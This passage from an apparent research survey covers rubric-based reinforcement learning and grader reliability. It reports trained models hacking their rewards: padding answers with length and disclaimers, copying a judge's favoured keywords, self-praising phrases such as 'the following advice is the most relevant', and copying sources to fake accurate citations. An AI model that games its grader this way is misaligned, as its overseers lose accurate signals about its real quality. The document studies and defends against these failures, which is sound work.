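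Spending nearly all the labels on flagged items would be a mistake. With 450 flagged and 50 unflagged items, the margin is 2.6 points, which is worse than ignoring the machine labels. There is also a 56% chance that the 50 unflagged items include no missed violations. The developer would then estimate the violation rate at about 8% and have no sign that any violations were missed.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that active selection can also produce noisy estimates and wide intervals when a model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, address this by learning from the data how much the model's confidence should influence which cases are chosen. Skyler Wu (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested a method that updates its choices as labels arrive.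 It beat an earlier adaptive method in the vast majority of settings across eight datasets, but comparisons with plain random sampling showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes hurt.

Most of this evidence is about estimating averages and other statistics, not training a model on preferences. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends active selection to quantities that compare cases with one another, and to training losses built from those quantities. Xia and colleagues leave active selection for preference training to future work.

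For the self-harm page, the developer could start by labeling conversations on which the graders disagree or are unsure, such as the nurse's question about a dangerous dose. But the graders can all be confident and wrong, as they might be with the student's joke about his exam, so the developer should always label a random sample of the cases on which the graders confidently agree too.

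## What happens when a model is trained hard against the signal

Developers usually measure a grader's accuracy on replies that the model wrote before training, but training changes the replies. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more common, including those the grader scored too high by mistake, so an error that affects one reply in a thousand before training can affect nearly all of them afterward.

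Take a grader for the self-harm page, and suppose that 20% of the original model's replies to a distressed user are good and score 0.5. Nearly all the rest are bad and score 0. One reply in a thousand just lists crisis lines for forty countries, and the grader wrongly gives it a 1. The grader is 99.9% accurate on ordinary replies, and a small trusted set could easily contain no such list. If training fully maximises the reward minus a KL penalty of strength β, it multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(r / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A weaker penalty lets the model move further:

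| Penalty strength β | Good replies | Lists of crisis lines | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.5% | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 72% | 4% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 42% | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 1% | 99% | 1.00 |

Training helps a lot at first. Somewhere below a β of 0.2, over-optimisation begins and good replies become rarer. The developer sees only the last column, which looks better in every row. A trusted set collected before training won't reveal the problem either, which is one reason to go back to experts during training.

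Reward hacking means gaining reward without gaining quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias. This can happen without anyone directing the model towards the bias. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that learned to copy keywords its judge favoured because this was an easier way to score than giving precise answers.

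### How much training a set of labels can support

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the classic study of over-optimisation, used a large reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its labels. Optimising against the smaller models first raised the score the large model gave, then lowered it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how this depends on the number of labels. They proved that, in a simplified setting, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

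σ × sqrt( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, K is the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, the gain is at most 0.54σ with eight comparisons, 2.5σ with a thousand and 3.9σ with a hundred thousand. With a thousand comparisons, the logarithm is about 3, and letting K grow beyond that risks over-optimisation without raising the limit.

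The proof assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside it. A reward model may therefore do better if it starts with useful prior knowledge, which the few-example methods rely on. Still, the general pattern held up well in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, where the square root of the smaller of log M and K explained 97 to 99% of the variation in results. As in the earlier study, a large reward model was used in place of people.

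### A cheap grader and a panel of judges

Rubrics seem harder to exploit than an ordinary reward model because each criterion is narrow. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own weighted rubric. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and expensive.

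A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same replies against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. On replies from the original model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

The researchers wanted to know how much of what the model learned was real. Every 25 training steps, they picked out the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

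exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

For example, if the grader newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three judges reject the credit for the one weighted 3, the rate is 3 / 10, or 30%. A credit that even one judge accepts doesn't count as exploitation, so the measure is conservative.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
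|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel judged about two in three new credits to be wrong. This rate can rise because wrong credits become more common or because genuine improvements run out, and both probably happened. The training grader's score kept climbing, while the panel's levelled off. Larger models didn't help. For versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

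A separate test suggests that the replies did get worse. On HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, the model trained with the weak grader improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader scored 31.6% at step 450, close to its best score.

### Three kinds of grader failure

The runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each one in a sentence and a smaller model sort the explanations, which revealed three kinds of failure in similar proportions. Rule 2 of the self-harm page, which tells the assistant to acknowledge the user's feeling and name a crisis service they can reach, could suffer from all of them:

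| Failure | Share | How it could affect rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The reply names a service but ignores the feeling |
| The grader reads in something the reply doesn't state | 34.6% | The reply mentions that "help is available", and the grader assumes it named a service |
| The grader accepts something merely related | 29.4% | The reply gives a French user an American number |

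GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of kinds was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A developer can therefore look for these weaknesses before training starts. Splitting rule 2 into separate criteria for the feeling, the service and the country should prevent most wrong credits of the first kind, although the grader could still misjudge each part.

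### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect grader can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. To look for this second problem, the team took the final medical model trained with the strong grader and had the panel compare its replies with the original model's. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the replies from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

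| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the rubric had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate reply, so they were applying a different specification rather than judging neutrally. Someone who wanted thorough answers might care less about the loss of conciseness, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to defend.

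A likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong.

A rubric with two criteria shows how this favours length. Suppose a reply to the nurse's question about painkillers earns 9 points for stating a particular fact and 1 point for containing no false statement. The model has no information about which fact earns the points. Each sentence it writes has a 20% chance of stating that fact and a 10% chance of being false.

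| Sentences | States the fact | No false statement | Reward with weights 9 and 1 | Reward with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 74% | 53% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 99.6% | 7% | 0.90 | 0.53 |

The reward is highest at 25 sentences when the weights are 9 and 1, and two or three of those sentences will usually be false. With equal weights, the reward is highest at six sentences.

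The trained medical model behaved much like this. Its replies grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the share of "contains something" criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. For safety disclaimers, the share rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of "avoids something" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Replies that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to include more false claims, but mostly because they made more claims overall, and the share of claims that were false hardly changed. These are correlations, and the team did not test the explanation by training a model on rebalanced rubrics.

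### Judges that are also language models

The panel's verdicts can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with about 3,200 expert judgements in each field, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, scored 80, so by this measure it was as good as the panel members. Some of the credits the panel marked as wrong may therefore reflect panel errors or criteria open to more than one reading. GPT-4o-mini scored about 76 in medicine and 75 in science, and its rising exploitation rate is harder to attribute to panel error. A constant bias in the panel would not make the rate climb, although a bias against the longer replies that appear late in training might.

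Questions with checkable answers avoid this difficulty. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions earned steadily higher reward while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

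The decline also started early. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so watching how far the model had moved would have given little warning.

### Stronger graders and earlier stopping

A stronger grader directly reduces grader failure. It also helped somewhat with the second problem, an incomplete rubric. In ratings made without a rubric, the strong grader reduced the loss of overall quality from about 2.3 points to 1 in medicine, and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science. But the trained science model still won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original, so the better grader did not make up for the incomplete rubric.

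Rewriting a weak grader's instructions may not be a good substitute. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that tighter score definitions, caps on the score for known defects, and explicit verification steps did not fix the judge. The study checked the judge against expert labels for 54 code repositories.

A developer who can only afford a weak grader can at least stop training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for this that needs no outside judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the trained model's own prompt and had it write ten replies to each of 300 questions. They then measured how probable the model found those replies with and without the rubric in the prompt:

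gap = average over tokens of [ log P(token without rubric) − log P(token with rubric) ]

If a token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, it contributes ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ −0.22 to the gap. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write without the rubric the way it would with it. Once the gap stops shrinking, further training is probably teaching the model to get higher scores from the grader instead.

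In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training grader's score always peaked at or near the end, so it didn't help in choosing when to stop. In medical runs with three sizes of model, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% for stopping at the training grader's peak.

This signal can detect grader failure but not an incomplete rubric, because it measures how closely the model follows the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

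### Rubric Dropout

Another way to train with a cheap grader is to vary its criteria so that the model can rely less on its mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. It scored all replies to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, checked the model's progress on separate medical and science tests.

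Randomly removing half the criteria halves a reply's average lead over its competitors, but GRPO's standardisation of rewards largely cancels that change. The main remaining effect is noise in the reward, which is greatest for replies that rely on one criterion. Suppose one reply leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four. With half the criteria missing, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than an answer that is better all round. Yang and colleagues present this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

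The table shows Claude's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600, and the best score that each model reached at any point without dropout.

| Model and test | Best score without dropout | Late score, no dropout | Late score, 30% dropped | Late score, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
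| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. Every score late in training with dropout is lower than the best score without it, and for the largest model the gap in science is about ten points. A developer who knows when to stop would gain more by stopping training then than by using dropout, but could also use dropout to limit the loss from stopping too late.

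The medical gains are also uncertain. The largest, 3 points for the 4B model, came from one run, and a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout. The science gains are mostly larger, but each comes from one run. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric was left.

Many rubrics repeat the same requirement, so a shortcut can still work when one copy is dropped. If three criteria are near-duplicates and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit. This added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to the late scores, although the largest gain was again for the 4B medical model, where repeated runs gave inconsistent results.

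Dropout mainly addresses grader failure. For the 8B science model, it cut the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected from 37.3% to 29.5%. Dropout only removes criteria, so it can't penalise a fault that the full rubric doesn't cover.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Missing criteria have to be found and added. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this before training by having language models attack the rubric. Their method, RubricArmor, works as follows:

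1. One model writes a reply that should satisfy every criterion but contains a serious fault.
2. A grader checks that the reply gets full marks, and a separate judge checks that the fault is real and serious.
3. Another model revises the rubric so that the reply loses marks.
4. A reviewer checks that the new criteria catch the fault and that the useful old ones survive.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris. A reply that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks, so the revised rubric also checks the location. The method also requires each criterion to test one thing, which should make the grader less likely to accept replies that meet only half of a requirement.

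On nine sets of paired replies, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better reply a higher score in 77.1% of cases, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing a faulty reply. In one test, the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

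Training three small models on these rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric-writing methods. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, while the best competing method reached 32.4%. The adjustment makes it less likely that the model won just by writing more. But this is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the team did not track whether quality fell as training continued.

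RubricArmor is the only one of these remedies aimed mainly at incomplete rubrics, and it can repair only the faults its quality judge detects. If the judge doesn't treat giving a French user an American hotline as a fault, the attack fails and the rubric doesn't change. The developer can avoid this by giving the judge the self-harm page. But the page has no rule for the woman writing her will, so the judge would have to detect the danger in her conversation without a rule to apply.

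## Updating the signal with new expert feedback during training

Reinforcement learning can produce faults that a repair made before training, such as *RubricArmor*'s, did not anticipate, because people writing a specification can cover only the replies they have seen or can imagine. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project in which the trained model began to praise its own answers with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often led the grader to mark the answer as relevant. Someone writing a rubric for a chemistry question would be unlikely to forbid this, because the original model didn't do it.

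A developer can instead go back to the experts while training is under way:

1. Train the model against the current grader for a fixed number of steps.
2. Have the expert score a sample of new outputs.
3. If the average score has held up since the last check, return to step 1.
4. If it has clearly fallen, stop and have the expert write judgements of current outputs.
5. Update the grader with these judgements and resume training.

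The third step catches over-optimisation early, which matters because over-optimisation is hard to reverse. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) measured how many expert judgements such a loop needs and which way of updating the grader works best.

### Two writing tasks and a stand-in expert

In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on given topics. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. No program can check either kind of output. The grader started as the same model that was being trained. A stronger model (Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories, Opus 4.5 for the plans) took the place of the human expert. It critiqued each output in detail and scored it from 0 to 100.

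A stand-in can give far more judgements than a person, so Ye and Benton could also train directly on the expert's scores for comparison. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They report other methods by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (score after the method − starting score) / (score after direct training − starting score)

A method that improves the stories by 13.7 points therefore recovers 35% of the gap. The 100% mark is somewhat arbitrary, because direct training eventually made the outputs too repetitive, so the researchers chose the cutoff by hand.

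| How the grader is updated | Gap recovered, stories | Expert judgements, stories | Gap recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | For checks only | 39% |
| New rubrics | Up to 35% | 3,000 | 35% |
| Two examples for each topic | 35% | 5,000 | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning, smallest run | 80% | 7,500 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, largest run | 100% | 50,000 | 100% |
| Direct training on expert scores | 100% | 150,000 | 100% |

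The gaps recovered are approximate, and the last three totals for stories are calculated from the ratios that Ye and Benton give. Rubrics used one-fiftieth as many judgements as direct training, but 3,000 critiques would still take 500 hours if a person needs ten minutes to read a story and write a critique.

### New instructions for the grader

The stand-in expert saw ten outputs with its own judgements and the weak grader's, then wrote a rubric to bring the two sets of judgements closer together. On stories, the first revision helped but later ones added little, and the revised graders soon gave nearly every story a high score. On plans, revising the rubric worked no better than keeping the original grader and stopping training in time. Haiku was already a much better grader than Qwen, so it probably had less to gain from instructions.

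The researchers used most of the 3,000 judgements to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation, and only a small part to write the rubrics. In each round on stories, they generated 20 rubrics, tested them all on the same 800 judged stories and averaged the scores from the best three. They also had the expert judge about 100 new stories after every 50 training steps.

The test measured how well the grader and the expert agreed on stories written for the same prompt, since reinforcement learning compares replies in this way. Let A be the grader's standardised score for a story, R the expert's score and η the size of the training step. Training makes stories with a high A more likely, so the expert's average score should change by roughly

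η × average of (R × A)

Suppose two stories are equally likely and have expert scores of 70 and 50. If the grader ranks the better story higher, A is +1 for that story and −1 for the other, and the expected change is η × (70 − 50) / 2, or 10η. If it ranks the worse story higher, the expected change is −10η.

This estimate was too optimistic, mostly predicting gains even while the expert's score was falling, perhaps because stories can suddenly become incoherent or far too long. Agreement was useful for choosing between similar graders, but it couldn't replace the regular checks. Measuring it precisely also took about a thousand judgements, which is why choosing a rubric took so much more work than writing one.

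Putting five judged outputs in the grader's prompt worked worse than rubrics. Some of these graders agreed closely with the expert at first, but the trained model exploited them sooner. Using separate examples for each story topic did as well as rubrics but took more judgements. Ye and Benton also found that picking the outputs on which the grader was least consistent, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than picking at random. Quality varied more between two rubrics written from the same outputs than between selection methods, so a developer would do better to write several rubrics and test them.

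### Fine-tuning the grader

Fine-tuning changes the grader's weights so that it reproduces the expert's whole judgement, including the critique. Fine-tuning on a small batch of stories made the grader agree less with the expert, so the method needs thousands of judgements at the start. The smallest run on stories began with 3,000 judgements and added 1,500 at each update. A run with three times as many judgements recovered about the same share of the gap, mainly because training became unstable in later rounds.

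Haiku recovered the whole gap on plans with about a tenth of the judgements that direct training used, probably around 10,000 compared with on the order of 100,000. Fine-tuned graders were harder to exploit, and the researchers could update them on a fixed schedule, every 250 to 800 steps, instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

Ye and Benton also tested whether the grader needs judgements of outputs from later in training. They trained the original story model from the beginning against the grader from each successive round. The first grader, which had received expert judgements only on the original model's stories, did not recover the full gap, but the second and third did. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the original model's, but the later graders agreed more on stories produced after several hundred training steps. The later graders had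 also received more judgements in total, which could explain some of the difference, but extra judgements alone should have improved agreement on the early stories too.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when the correct score came from running an experiment instead of from an expert. One model proposed research steps and another predicted their results. When the researchers left the predictor unchanged, its predicted rewards were off by about 2.0 after 96 training steps. When they periodically updated it with results from real runs, the error was 0.85 at step 96 and fell to 0.17 by step 128, after another update.

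### Written feedback and scores

Suppose the assistant from the self-harm page starts answering distressed users with crisis lines for forty countries. An expert could give this reply 10 out of 100, but the grader might attribute the low score to the reply's length or cold tone. If she writes that someone in danger can't search a list for the right number, the grader can apply that reason to other replies.

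Ye and Benton's results suggest that such reasons matter more than the scores. They trained one story grader to predict only the expert's scores, using as many judgements as the largest fine-tuning run. The trained model began to exploit it within 200 steps after every update. Another grader learned from critiques without scores:

1. The grader reads a story along with the expert's critique and writes its own judgement.
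2. A filter removes judgements that mention the critique.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the grader to write the remaining judgements from the story alone.

This recovered about 80% of the gap with the same number of expert judgements as the smallest run, so leaving out the scores made almost no difference. The comparison with the scores-only grader is less conclusive because that grader outputs a number directly, while the others reason in words first, and the reasoning may itself make a grader harder to exploit.

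Critiques written by people also seem to help. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded two small graders for choosing the right reply and for making the same main arguments as human critics. Both did better on held-out comparisons than graders rewarded only for the right choice. A likely reason, given in *EnGRICH* (2026), is that a grader choosing between two replies can be right for bad reasons, which training then reinforces. The *EnGRICH* method uses a small set of human critiques to learn how to judge a grader's reasoning, then applies this to preference pairs that have no critiques. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) had already used a small amount of human-written feedback to train models for summarisation and programming.

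### Revising rubrics without an expert

Rezaei and colleagues reduce the experts' work further by having a language model propose new criteria during training. People write the original rubric for each prompt. At each step, o3-mini compares eight pairs of replies, each pairing a reply from the current model with one from an earlier version. It writes new criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight per prompt. The grader then scores the replies on the original and new criteria together.

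Their theoretical argument is that an incomplete rubric distorts each training update by at most

S × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria)

where S measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding criteria that belong in the rubric lowers this limit. The argument gives no assurance that o3-mini will choose the right ones.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. "Online" means that the comparison replies came from the model just before the current update.

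| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Same, plus criteria from single replies | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Same, plus online criteria from pairs | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Online criteria added nearly 9 points to the AlpacaEval win rate but only 2.4 after adjusting for length, so much of the gain probably came from longer replies. Comparing pairs of replies worked better than examining them one at a time.

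A later test was less encouraging. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, reran the method on medical questions alongside their own, which trains a rubric writer together with the model. The rubric writer earns reward for criteria that separate good replies from bad ones and cover different qualities. It also earns reward for staying close to rubrics written by physicians, and for helping the model improve its replies by those rubrics' standards. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, as a percentage of available points for the medical tests and of instructions followed completely for FollowBench:

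| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed physician rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Rezaei and colleagues' method | 8.0 | 38.7 | 23.7 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without physician rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, Rezaei and colleagues' method scored about the same as fixed rubrics on HealthBench Hard. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and the same model graded both training and the medical tests, so some of the EvoRubrics gains may come from exploiting that grader. Still, removing the physicians' rubrics lowered scores most on the tests that differed from the training data, which suggests that a rubric writer needs something to keep it close to the original specification.

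In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) keep the initial criteria throughout training. They also add new criteria at each step and keep the new ones on which current replies differ most. For example, when their AI research assistant copied text from its sources to make its citations look accurate, a new criterion could penalise the copying. Adding criteria improved average scores by up to 2 points over the initial criteria alone, and the gap widened as training continued.

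Other methods remove criteria that nearly every reply meets. *RARE* (2026) replaces them with checks for remaining differences, and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches to revising the rubric when rewards stop distinguishing between replies. Removing a criterion is risky when it enforces a safety rule, such as the self-harm page's ban on giving methods. If every reply obeys the ban, the criterion doesn't help compare them, but it would still penalise the first reply that breaks it.

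Revisions based on the model's own replies can also drift towards whatever the model already does. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) therefore allows changes to a criterion's wording but not to its requirement. For instance, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts a rewording only if it improves agreement with reference judgements on held-out cases and passes a check on its meaning. The full method raised accuracy on a medical test by 6 to 20 points over a fixed grader, but it also changed how the grader awards credit, so the revised wording may account for only part of the gain.

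### Replacing the stand-in with a person

A human expert would slow the loop down. Each update in the smallest fine-tuning run needs 1,500 new judgements, which would take 250 hours at ten minutes each. Five experts would need more than a working week. Meanwhile, training would have to pause or continue with an outdated grader.

Checks for over-optimisation become less sensitive when they use fewer judgements. Suppose the scores of individual stories have a standard deviation of 10 points. Comparing two checks of 100 stories each can reliably detect a fall of about 3 points. With 25 stories in each, the fall would have to be nearly 6 points, a large part of the 14 points that rubrics gained. Experts could improve the comparison by judging old and new replies to the same prompts side by side, without knowing which is which. This would also prevent an expert who becomes stricter over the weeks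 from mistaking her own strictness for a decline in the model.

The stand-in, Opus 4.1, wasn't perfectly consistent either. Its repeated scores for the same story had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. A strong model may be a reasonable substitute on narrow questions. On individual rubric criteria, the judges used by Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another. Judging fiction or replies to someone in distress leaves more room for taste, and experts' critiques may contradict each other. A grader trained on all of them could learn a mixture of standards that none of the experts holds.

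Opus may also have been unusually easy for Haiku to imitate, because both are Claude models. A clinician's critiques would probably be shorter and leave more unstated, and Ye and Benton's results don't show how many such critiques a grader would need. They tested only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method.
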